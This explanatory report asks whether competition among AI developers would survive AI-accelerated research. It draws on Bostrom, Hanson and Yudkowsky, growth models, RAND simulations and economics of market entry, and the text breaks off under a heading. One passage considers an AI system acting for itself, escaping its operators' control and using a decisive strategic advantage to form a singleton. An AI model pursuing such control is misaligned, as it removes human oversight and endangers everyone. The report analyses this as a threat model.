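# Whether rivals could still compete after AI speeds up discovery

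## The claim that competition would survive, and the claim it answers

AI developers use their own systems to help build the next ones: to write code, run experiments and investigate why experiments fail. If one developer's AI became able to do a year's worth of research in a month, could anyone else still compete?

Some people expect the first developer to speed up discovery with AI to leave every rival behind permanently. Others expect rivals to catch up and new ones to appear. The two groups often misunderstand each other, partly because "ahead" has two meanings. In this report, the leader is the developer, state or AI system with the most capable AI, and a follower is any rival behind it. The leader's advantage can be measured as a calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader had the capabilities the follower has now, or as a capability gap, which is the difference in what their systems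 can do at the same moment.

A sharp speed-up makes these two measures diverge. If a follower is three months behind at the old pace, the leader is ahead by three months of research. Once the leader's AI does a year's research every month, the same three-month lead equals three years of research at the old pace. Even if the follower reaches the same speed three months later and stays only three months behind, the leader's systems will still draw on three more years of such research. It is unclear how much more capable that would make them, since research may yield less as the easy discoveries run out.

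### Four steps to a lead that does not last

The case for lasting competition starts from the premise that discovery in a complex world takes trials, data and time as well as reasoning. A better thinker can choose better experiments, but a drug still has to act in a patient's body and a factory still has to produce a new chip. AI research is similarly limited by compute, the computing power developers use to train, run and experiment on AI systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), an account of OpenAI's own figures, gives two reasons progress could slow: tasks that resist automation could take up more and more of researchers' time, and compute could become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

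The second step is that knowledge leaks, or somebody else rediscovers it. Spillover is knowledge that reaches a follower from the leader's work, whether or not the leader wants it to. It happens when employees change jobs or researchers publish. Even learning only that a method works lets a follower skip some dead ends. AI adds two channels. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has released the trained parameters. A follower can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Leaders take distillation seriously. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's November 2026 statement that it had strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation.

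Third, rivals have the means and the motive to respond. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading guide on the forum LessWrong, includes a guest note with rough numbers from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its advantage outweighs the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. In the comments he added that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also expected such a group to sell or lease its technology early, because a technology is worth more when more people use it.

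Christiano's calculation depends heavily on where the team starts. A developer with a hundred times the budget needs a hundredth of the gain. It also depends on who counts as "everyone else", because a leader in AI research competes with other AI developers, who make up a small part of the world economy. Christiano himself wrote that if AI research suddenly turned from a small part of the world's wealth into most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought such an abrupt, unforeseen change was unlikely.

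The fourth step, that leads stay partial and temporary, is supposed to follow from these three. It does only if leakage and response shrink a lead faster than the advantages of being ahead extend it. The first three steps give reasons to expect delay for the leader and help for the follower, but they don't establish how fast either effect would be, which is largely what the dispute is about.

The conclusion also covers both existing rivals and newcomers, who face different obstacles. A lead is contestable if either group can realistically close or overturn it. An existing rival already has compute, trained staff and paying customers, so it mainly needs to get the missing knowledge before the gap grows too wide. A newcomer has to raise the money for all of that, and its backers have to believe that there will still be a place in the market when it arrives. Competition could therefore survive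 among three or four established developers, who might keep overtaking one another for decades, even if nobody new ever joined them.

### The first to accelerate wins

The mathematician I. J. Good made the best-known early version of the opposing claim in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than they could, and that machine could design a better one again. He called the result an intelligence explosion, meaning self-improvement in which each gain makes the next come faster. Recursive self-improvement is the broader term for AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones still. This can continue without an explosion if each round brings a smaller gain than the last.

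Developers disagree about how much of the work AI must do alone before the wider term applies. Some count any feedback from AI on improving a model, while others count only a fully autonomous process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* The computer scientist John Thickstun points out in the article that the process has gone on for years under the looser definition, because people have used one generation of models to write code for the next.

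Good compared machines with people, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how far one AI project might be ahead of another. In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), he asks whether a single project could come to dictate the future. As KatjaGrace summarizes it, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as having enough technological and other advantages for complete world domination. A project that used this advantage to set up a single decision-making body, strong enough to solve all the major global coordination problems, would have created what he calls a singleton.

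In Bostrom's account, a project gains the decisive advantage if its capability gets far enough ahead of the others'. A faster takeoff, meaning a faster climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it, widens the gap. The gap also depends on how quickly ideas spread, whether governments regulate the winner or seize its gains, and how easy it is to stay ahead once far ahead. Bostrom thinks a fast enough takeoff could outweigh the spread of ideas and government action. As in the arithmetic of the three-month follower, if progress accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence, meaning ability far above the best human minds.

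Bostrom held that even a rival that watched the leader closely might need months to change its approach. Larks, a reader of the chapter, objected in the discussion under KatjaGrace's guide that a government with access to the leader's code could run it. Another reader, DanielFilan, replied that the follower might take a while to accept that its own approach would lose, and that the code might suit only the leader's hardware. Both replies describe delays, and whether a delay of weeks matters again depends on how fast the leader is moving.

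The view has prominent supporters in the industry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects expert statements and calls this family of opinions the dominance doctrine. Its supporters argue that AI systems will take over most or all of the work of AI research, so the skill of human experts will no longer limit the pace. They expect AI to ease any shortage of compute or energy, perhaps by speeding up the design and production of better chips. The pace would then depend only on the ability of the best available AI, and any gap between the leader and the rest could only grow. The paper quotes, among others, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness* and thinks a lead of mere months could prove decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. It also quotes an investor presentation by the AI developer Anthropic, which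 forecast that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles.

Anthropic's forecast refers to "companies", in the plural, so a small group of leaders that no outsider can join would fulfil it. Such a group would also fit the half of the opposing claim that concerns existing rivals. The rest of the doctrine depends on its answer to shortages. If AI can design a better chip in a week but the factory still takes years to build, the leader has to wait and its followers gain time. This is the same point as the first of the four steps, and the formal conditions for an intelligence explosion depend on much the same thing.

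### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Most of these positions took shape before Bostrom's book, in an exchange that began on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI theory, argued that a single system in a single project could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world, a scenario since known as "foom". The economist Robin Hanson expected growth to stay spread out, with many projects improving at once and trading parts and ideas. In his view, even very fast progress would grow the whole economy without putting any one project far ahead.

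Hanson has framed the disagreement as being about "architectural" innovations, which KatjaGrace understood to mean innovations with a large effect. If a few deep insights into the design of a mind account for most of its ability, whoever finds them first may jump far ahead, but if ability comes from a great many small pieces, nobody will be first to find them all. Hanson took the second view. He said that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference relative to other reasonable choices, and that getting a lot of detail right had mattered far more.

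That is one man's experience, and by his own account it had ended twenty years before the guide appeared in 2014. Later events support both sides. The transformer, a network design from researchers at Google, became the basis of most large language models. It also spread across the industry, because the researchers published it in 2017. An architectural insight can be as powerful as Yudkowsky supposed and still give its finder no lasting lead if others learn of it. Hanson's position would be harder to defend if the finder kept such an insight secret and immediately used it to find the next one.

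KatjaGrace notes that one project could also open a large gap without a single great insight, by growing faster than the others for long enough. She adds a point that supports Hanson. Bostrom defines a "crossover" as the point at which a system's own work begins to contribute more to its improvement than outside work does. Before that point, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed. A leader would then reach the crossover with capable rivals close behind, at least when the gap is measured in time.

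### What a leader might win, and who the leader is

People on both sides use "win" to mean at least three things. The mildest is a temporary lead: the leader has better systems for some months or years, earns more from them, and then loses its edge. The next is lasting economic dominance. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower cannot restore the balance. The last is Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", the power to overrule everyone.

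Evidence that a company would dominate its market is weak evidence that it would gain strategic power. It could dominate for decades and still obey its government, pay taxes and lose a lawsuit. KatjaGrace points out that very capable AI need not give anyone strategic power either. The copies of one AI system could together outdo all of humanity's efforts while many different parties controlled them, each for its own ends. She considers this the usual outcome for new technologies. Arguments about strategic domination therefore need separate premises about weapons, defences and the will to use them.

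Whether the leader is a firm or a state matters just as much. A firm depends on investors, customers and suppliers, and it is subject to a state that can inspect it, regulate it or take it over. That state may also be trying to catch up with the firm's capability, but it needs no AI of its own to stop the firm. A leading state has no such authority above it. It can pay for research out of taxes and keep the results off the market, which weakens Christiano's point about early sales. But other states will treat its lead as a security matter and may respond with more than research.

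The third kind of leader is an AI system acting for itself. Amadori and colleagues treat this case separately. The dominance doctrine assumes that the operators of a superintelligent system can keep control of it, while what they call the extinction doctrine holds that humanity will probably lose that control. If that happened, the developer that built the system would become one more follower. Bostrom also judged a superintelligence more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to form a singleton. Rivalry between developers would give little protection in this case unless a person or another machine could still restrain the leading system.

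### How much AI speeds up AI research now

The fullest figures on present progress come from the laboratories, and outsiders can check few of them. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human labour in its research organisation, though agents still rarely did the high-level planning, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic said the same month that its model Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August. "Led", the Los Angeles Times explains, means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. Yet Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. On 17 November OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its newest models. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI places GPT-6.2 Astra at its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, making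 it the first model at that level to be released outside the company. OpenAI had put none of its GPT-5.6 models there. The tests behind the new rating include finding out why an experiment failed, writing faster code for a chip and cutting the training time of a small language model. These tasks are well defined, and a model can do well on them without choosing what to research.

Hours of agent effort are also a poor measure of the speed of progress, since an agent may spend them on work that nobody would have paid a person to do. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting by the laboratories on how much of their models' improvement came from ideas that AI produced. They add that no system disclosed by a developer sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. OpenAI wrote in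 September that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

One recent outside estimate comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that METR estimated AI research inside Anthropic was moving at about 1.9 times its old pace, and potentially as much as 3 times. The estimate concerns an internal model newer than the one Anthropic released that month. Anthropic did not treat its own threshold for this kind of risk as crossed, which thezvi finds hard to reconcile with METR's estimate. At 1.9 times the old pace, a year's research takes a little over six months, and at 3 times it takes four. A developer that does a year's research in one month is working at 12 times the old pace.

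## Growth models of whether a lead widens or shrinks

Suppose two developers do the same research in the same order, one of them half a year after the other. The follower may stay close behind or fall hopelessly far back, depending on how strongly the progress they are both making feeds on itself. Economists who model AI research often start from one equation for that feedback:

dA/dt = kA^r

A stands for the capability of a developer's AI systems, and dA/dt for how fast it is rising. The constant k sets the general pace, so more compute or better staff would raise k. The exponent r describes how much present capability helps with further progress. At r = 0 it doesn't help, and A rises by the same amount every year. At r = 1, doubling capability doubles the speed, so growth is exponential. Above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the speed.

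Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what might determine r if AI did all the research. He takes a standard model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones and uses A to measure how efficiently the AI uses its chips. Greater efficiency yields more research labour from the same hardware, which raises r. But researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and each discovery leaves harder ones to make. So r exceeds 1 only if the extra labour, after duplication, outweighs the growing difficulty. Because A measures efficiency, the model describes a growing workforce of equally clever AI researchers. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

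### Half a year behind, at three exponents

Set k to 1, start the leader at A = 1, and keep the follower on the leader's path, half a year late.

With r = 0.5, the leader's capability after t years is (1 + t/2)². After two years the leader is at 4 and a follower half a year behind is at about 3.06, so the leader's capability is 1.31 times the follower's. After ten years they are at 36 and about 33.1, and the ratio is 1.09. The ratio falls even though the follower hasn't sped up or copied anything, because half a year of progress becomes a smaller part of the total.

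With r = 1, capability grows as e^t and the leader stays 1.65 times ahead for as long as the growth lasts.

With r = 2, capability is 1/(1 − t), which approaches infinity at the end of the first year. At year 0.9 the leader is at 10 and the follower at 1.67, a ratio of 6. At year 0.99 the leader is at 100 and the follower at 1.96, a ratio of 51. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The equation would stop fitting reality sometime before the end of the year, but the gap could already be enormous.

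A gap can be measured as a difference as well as a multiple. In the r = 0.5 case, the difference between the two developers grows from 0.94 to 2.94 while the multiple shrinks. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale. Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Any claim that a lead in "capability" is widening therefore needs a stated scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

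### A faster pace is enough

A lead can become very large without r going above 1. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) recounts a 2019 argument by Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, that gradual, continuous progress could produce a decisive advantage. His argument, like the earlier example of the three-month follower, relies on the fact that the capability gap can grow while the calendar lag stays fixed.

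For example, suppose r = 1 and k rises from 1 to 10 for the leader, then does the same for the follower six months later. The leader starts 1.65 times ahead. During the six months in which only the leader has sped up, that multiple climbs to e^5, or about 148, and it stays there once the follower is growing at the new pace too. Growth is exponential throughout, and the calendar lag remains six months.

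If k rose to 10 over several years instead of all at once, the multiple would grow more slowly but still end up at 148.

This result depends on the lag staying fixed. If the follower's lag also shrank tenfold, to about 18 days, the leader's A would again be 1.65 times the follower's. The lag might shrink this way if it consists mostly of research that the follower's own AI can now do faster. It might stay the same if the follower is waiting for a data centre, or if it first has to find out what the leader did. Even a 148-fold lead would not by itself be decisive in Bostrom's sense, since A may measure something as limited as how efficiently a system uses its chips.

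### How quickly spillovers would have to work

So far the follower has learned nothing from the leader. To add spillovers, suppose the leader would grow faster than the follower by D without them, and the follower closes a share s of the gap each year. D and the gap both refer to the logarithm of the leader's multiple, which economists use because it turns steady percentage growth into a straight line. The log gap then changes at a rate of D minus s times the gap. A gap smaller than D/s grows and a larger one shrinks, so the gap settles at D/s.

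If D is 0.35 and nothing leaks, the leader pulls away by about 42% a year and is 33 times ahead after ten years. An s of 0.7 is enough to halve the log gap in about a year if the leader stops adding to it. With that s and the same D, the log gap settles at 0.35/0.7, or 0.5, so the leader stays 1.65 times ahead even though its own research is still faster than the follower's.

If AI makes both developers' research ten times faster, the difference between their growth rates, D, also becomes ten times larger, rising to 3.5. With s still at 0.7, the log gap settles at 5, which puts the leader about 148 times ahead. If s doubled, that multiple would settle near 12. It would return to 1.65 only if s also rose tenfold, which would let the follower halve a gap in about five weeks.

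Competition therefore depends on whether spillovers speed up along with research, which varies by channel. Faster AI research would not make employees change jobs more often. Distillation could be much faster, but a leader could block it by keeping its best model for internal use. A follower's own AI could also get better at working out a method from a few hints. These considerations don't determine the value of s, so even if followers have caught up within about a year in the past, the gap after a speed-up could be small or huge.

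### The time it takes to go round the loop

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better AI instantly began work on the next slight improvement. In practice, somebody has to design a change, train or modify a system, check the result and put it to use. Ord calls the time taken by one round of this feedback loop the generation time.

He compares it to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The sound has to travel back before the microphone can amplify it again, so if the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. Those steps are too short to matter for most purposes, but the steps in AI research could last months or years.

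A growth curve can become vertical, reaching infinity by a fixed date, only if infinitely many steps fit before that date, because each step adds a finite amount. Ord proves that the curve becomes vertical if and only if the steps shorten so fast that their total time is finite and their gains add up without limit. Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI took over the work of doubling computer speed, and the first doubling took two years, the faster machines would need one year for the second and six months for the third. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If every step instead took at least some minimum time, say a week, only a limited number would fit into any finite period, and the curve would never become vertical, however much each step added.

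Ord thinks a floor of this kind is very likely. He says a loop takes seconds if it involves redesigning the software around a fixed model, months if it involves finding a better way of pretraining, and decades if it involves developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. The shortest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements unless the slower parts changed too.

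That rules out the most extreme growth, but a follower can still fall behind at an increasing rate while capability stays finite. If r = 2 again, but capability changes only once per generation, adding A² each time, the leader goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. The leader's advantage over a follower exactly one generation behind is first 2 to 1, then 3 to 1, 7 to 1 and 43 to 1.

Ord finds it plausible that each loop would instead improve capability by a fixed proportion. Growth would then speed up while generation times were falling and become exponential once they reached their minimum. The ratio of the leader's capability to that of a follower a fixed time behind would level off at a value that depends on that minimum. If each generation adds 20% to capability, a six-month lead gives a ratio of about 3 when generations take a month and about 115 when they take a week.

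In the last phase of Ord's account, capability approaches a ceiling and progress slows. A follower heading for the same ceiling would then close the gap without the leader's help. But the ceilings may differ. Ord lists limits of the hardware, the training data and the general type of algorithm, and adds that an ascent could stall early because of weaknesses in the AI that began it. A leader and a follower that share suppliers and methods would probably stop at similar levels, though the follower may no longer be independent by then.

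Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, and to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The exponent r can in principle be estimated for present-day AI research, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues tried to do so in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026). They ask whether AI has reached self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as progress that keeps getting faster through AI's own contribution, with no growth in staff or compute. In the equation, this means r is above 1 with k held fixed.

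Their estimate multiplies three numbers, one for each step of the loop. The first is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. They set it to 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much a more efficient algorithm raises capability. They find that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale on which the research group Epoch AI places models. The third is how much one more point of capability adds to research effort. This number is almost unknown, so they calculate that it would have to be above about 15% per point for the product to exceed 1. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic would reach that threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

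They also roughly estimate the actual value. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a survey since then, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that comes to about 9% a point, which is below the threshold.

The 9% is probably too high as an average, because the survey answers are very likely exaggerated, according to the paper, and labour is only one input to research. But the gain per point was rising over the period the average covers, so the latest points may have been worth more than the earlier ones. The paper does not rule out that AI will cross the threshold soon.

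The threshold is also uncertain, because it rests on the estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The paper also lists a newer estimate of ten times a year for all the techniques that go into a model. Using that figure in the same formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which would put the 9% above it. It is just as possible that the threshold should be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than before, each unit of them is producing less progress, which should raise the threshold. It seems that AI research is near the borderline and that nobody outside the laboratories can tell which side it is on. Ord's mathematics also shows that returns measured over a limited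 period can't establish whether growth will keep accelerating.

Crossing the threshold might also matter less than it sounds. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capability that improves algorithms from the broad capability that customers pay for. A leader's narrow capability could grow much faster while its broad capability gains little, perhaps because broad skills need data that better algorithms can't supply. The speedup could also be temporary. If training consists of two equally costly processes and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling.

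A lead can still grow when the loop is below the threshold. Better models bring in revenue, which buys compute, data and researchers for the next model, and this cycle doesn't require AI that does research. Cunningham and colleagues regard it as clearly at work already inside individual companies. They also expect that under a real acceleration, even small differences in technical skill between developers could lead to large gaps in capability and power.

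### Compute as a bottleneck

Most of the disagreement about r is about what happens when a developer gains many AI researchers but few extra chips. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If thinking and experiments are strict complements, like drivers and lorries, extra researchers add nothing once every chip is in use. If they are substitutes, better researchers can get the same knowledge from fewer or smaller experiments, and the feedback loop continues.

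In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI laboratories can substitute labour and compute for each other. When the relative prices of the two change, a laboratory that can easily swap them should shift its spending towards the cheaper one, so past spending gives some evidence of how replaceable each is. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, judged the results inconclusive. One open question is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, a fixed stock of chips allows fewer useful experiments as models get bigger.

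The cleanest test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and see what they achieve, but this would be expensive, and only a laboratory could do it. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would get done with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

A shortage of compute for training could matter as much as a shortage for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. For pretraining, efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading models and 1.5-fold at small scale. Over three years, that is a gain of nearly 16-fold for a large developer and less than 3.5-fold for a small one. In an extreme version of this pattern, automated research could produce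 new algorithms that brought no further gain until someone built the data centres to use them.

A compute bottleneck slows the leader, which leaves more time for knowledge to spread, but it also makes that knowledge less useful to a follower without chips. An established rival with a similar amount of compute would benefit most, since it could use whatever leaked, while the leader's cleverer researchers could not speed up its progress much. A newcomer with a good idea and a small budget would benefit least, because it would lack the compute to use what it knew. If compute is what limits everyone, the lead goes to whoever can buy the most of it, so the loop in which revenue pays for more chips matters again.

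### RAND's model of two blocs

Sytsma's RAND study, published in February 2026, is the fullest attempt to put all of these loops into one model. It introduced the term "decisive economic advantage". The model follows two economies, a leader and a follower, after AI can do any work that people do. Three gaps between them change over time: the quality of their technology (x), how widely they use AI in the economy (z), and the hardware they have to run it on (h). These produce a fourth gap, in income per person (y). All four are logarithms, so a gap of zero means the two economies are level.

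```
change in x per year = φ + λx·x + β·(z or h, whichever is smaller)
change in z per year = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h, if positive)
change in h per year = ψ + μ·y + λh·h
```

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. After that, whether the lead widens or shrinks depends on the feedback. Without its last term, the first line is the spillover formula from above, with φ in place of D. A negative λx means that the follower catches up, and at −0.14 half of the technology gap would close in about five years. A positive λx means that a technology gap makes itself larger, because the leader uses its better AI to improve its AI.

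The other terms connect the gaps. Developers learn how to improve their AI when it is widely used (β), and better AI is used more widely (ρ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, the shortage holds it back (τ).

A positive λx is enough to make the lead grow. Even if knowledge spreads and λx is negative, use and quality can drive each other up faster than the follower catches up, which Sytsma calls a development flywheel. With plentiful hardware, this happens when β times ρ exceeds λx times λz. In one of his illustrative cases, λx and λz are both −0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.9, so the lead grows because 0.81 exceeds 0.04. When hardware is scarce, the lead can grow through a third loop, in which income buys hardware, hardware allows wider use, wider use improves the technology, and better technology raises income. A chip shortage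 then protects the leader, because it can afford enough chips before the follower can.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of twenty years each, drawing most of the parameters at random from wide ranges. In half, investment followed productivity almost at once, and in the other half, capital built up slowly out of savings. He sorted the results by whether the gaps tended to close and, if not, by whether the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's.

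| Head start | Capital adjusts | Converged | Diverged, below hundredfold | Reached hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slowly | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slowly | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
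| 24 months | Slowly | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

About a fifth of the runs converged regardless of the length of the head start, which fits the mathematics because the conditions for divergence don't depend on it. A longer head start or faster investment only makes the extreme outcomes happen within the twenty years. The runs in the middle group count as cases of decisive economic advantage because their gaps tend to widen, but after twenty years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

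Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96%, had a positive λx. Another 80 reached it through hardware and reinvestment, and two through the flywheel alone. The runs with a positive λx took about ten years on average, and the others generally took longer.

These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes 62.5% of the draws positive by construction. Any positive draw meets the condition for divergence, because λz is always negative and β and ρ are never below zero. Sytsma describes the ranges as a way to explore deep uncertainty and does not present the results as a forecast.

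The results depend heavily on the sign of λx. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive value, and 1,942 of those (nearly 80%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 with a negative value, 82 (between 5% and 6%) reached that gap, and more than half converged. Someone who gave a positive λx a one-in-ten chance, but otherwise accepted the ranges, would expect a hundredfold gap in about 13% of cases. The model therefore does not settle the main question, which is whether a lead in AI technology reinforces itself faster than knowledge of the technology spreads.

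The upper end of the range, 0.50, is weakly supported. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software now improves at a log rate of about 1.4 a year and assumes that automated research would make this four times faster. He then assumes that half of the improvement counts towards the quality of technology and that a quarter of the speed-up survives as a lasting gap. This gives 0.53, which he rounds down. But this figure is a difference between two growth rates, the same kind of quantity as D, so it belongs with φ, as a steady push that spillovers can limit. In the term λx, it multiplies the gap itself and produces runaway growth. The two are equal only when the log gap is 1, meaning that the leader is 2.7 times ahead.

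In the model, catching up is also no easier when the gap is large. Sytsma notes that if followers far behind could catch up more easily because they have more to copy, some of the runaway cases would settle at a very large but finite gap. Other simplifications could change the results in either direction. The strength of each loop stays constant for twenty years, apart from the hardware limit, and the AI always does what its operators want.

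Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The stronger of two strategies combined tight controls on the leader's access to advanced chips with measures to slow its building of infrastructure. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, the medium-strength version prevented it in 67.5% of those with a negative λx but only 6.2% of those with a positive λx. The weaker strategy, which aimed to limit the use of the leader's AI in other countries, prevented it in 14.5% and 0.6% respectively. Acting earlier helped, especially against a self-reinforcing technology gap, where the strongest controls worked in about a quarter of cases if the follower imposed them early. These figures describe two blocs that can restrict each other's trade. A company trying to catch up with another has no such powers, and the model includes no third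 party that could enter the race.

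## Economic models of scale, entry and imitation

Some economists think the threat of entry can discipline even a monopolist. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, set out a theory of this threat that he had developed with John Panzar and Robert Willig. In a perfectly contestable market, a new firm has no disadvantage in production methods or perceived quality, and it can recover the money it spent on entering if it leaves. If a monopolist earns more than a normal return, a newcomer can copy its product, charge slightly less and leave with the profit before the monopolist changes its prices. Baumol calls this hit-and-run entry. The monopolist can prevent it only by keeping its prices low and avoiding waste.

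A monopolist disciplined by the threat of entry may still keep its monopoly for decades. Baumol's conditions also assume that newcomers already have technology as good as the monopolist's, so they apply to an AI leader only after its methods have spread. Baumol thought that real markets rarely, if ever, fully meet the conditions, and he offered them as a benchmark.

### Sunk costs at the frontier

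A monopolist's protection comes from sunk cost, which is money that a firm can't recover when it leaves the market. Tye (1989) distinguishes this from fixed cost, which stays the same however much the firm produces. A developer that rents chips for a year has a large fixed cost, but little of it is sunk if another firm will take over the lease.

The cost of a training run is almost entirely sunk, because the chip time and electricity cannot be recovered and the resulting model loses much of its value once somebody sells a better one. The cost of a data centre is only partly sunk, because its owner can sell the chips or rent them out, though for less once newer chips appear. A newcomer that rents chips avoids the cost of building a data centre but still has to pay for training.

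In Baumol's theory, a newcomer also expects to sell at the prices it saw before it entered. But an established AI developer has already paid for its training run, so it would rather cut its price close to the cost of running the model than lose customers. A newcomer that foresees this may stay out, even if today's prices look attractive.

Entry is much easier below the frontier. A firm can download an open-weight model, adapt it and sell access to it on rented chips, and it loses little if it leaves the market. Competition should therefore hold down the price of anything a good open-weight model can do, while the developers of the most capable systems remain protected.

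Large sunk costs also limit how many developers a market can support. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, describes John Sutton's argument that firms enter only if they expect enough profit to recover their sunk costs. Higher sunk costs therefore require a more concentrated market. If the cost of developing a leading model rises faster than the profit from selling it, some developers will have to drop out. But Sutton's argument gives only a minimum level of concentration, which Gilbert notes could be quite low, so it doesn't imply that a single developer will win.

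### Who will spend more on the next invention

A newcomer that can't match the leader's current technology may still invent the next one first. In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained why an established monopolist might outspend it. Suppose the monopolist earns 100 a year, and each firm would earn 40 if the newcomer patented a competing product. The monopolist would lose 60 if the newcomer got the patent, which is more than the 40 the newcomer would gain. The monopolist will therefore spend more to get the patent, and it may even leave it unused. The condition, according to Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017), is that the patent must cost less than the profit the monopolist saves by keeping the newcomer out.

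The result depends on competition lowering the firms' combined profit, here from 100 to 80, and on the higher spender being certain to get the invention. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that it also assumes nobody can sell the patent afterwards. If the patent can be sold, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race. The market might still end up with one seller, since the monopolist could buy the patent from the newcomer.

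Gilbert and Newbery expected their result to hold even when success was uncertain. Reinganum modelled that case in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (1983) and found the opposite. In a reply to Gilbert and Newbery under the same title, Reinganum (1984) concluded that the incumbent invests less than the challenger and so wins the patent less often.

The incumbent holds back because of the replacement effect, which Gilbert traces to Kenneth Arrow's work in 1962. Suppose a new technology is so good that its owner would take the whole market and earn 150. The newcomer would gain all of that, but the incumbent would gain only 50, because it already earns 100. If the newcomer is sure to succeed unless the incumbent gets there first, the incumbent will lose its 100 either way, so it has a strong reason to race. If nobody knows when the newcomer will succeed, the incumbent might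 keep its 100 for years, and its own research would end that income sooner.

The replacement effect is probably weak for a leading AI developer, which expects rivals to make its current model obsolete soon. It should be stronger for a company with an older business that AI might replace, such as web search.

### Long races and small head starts

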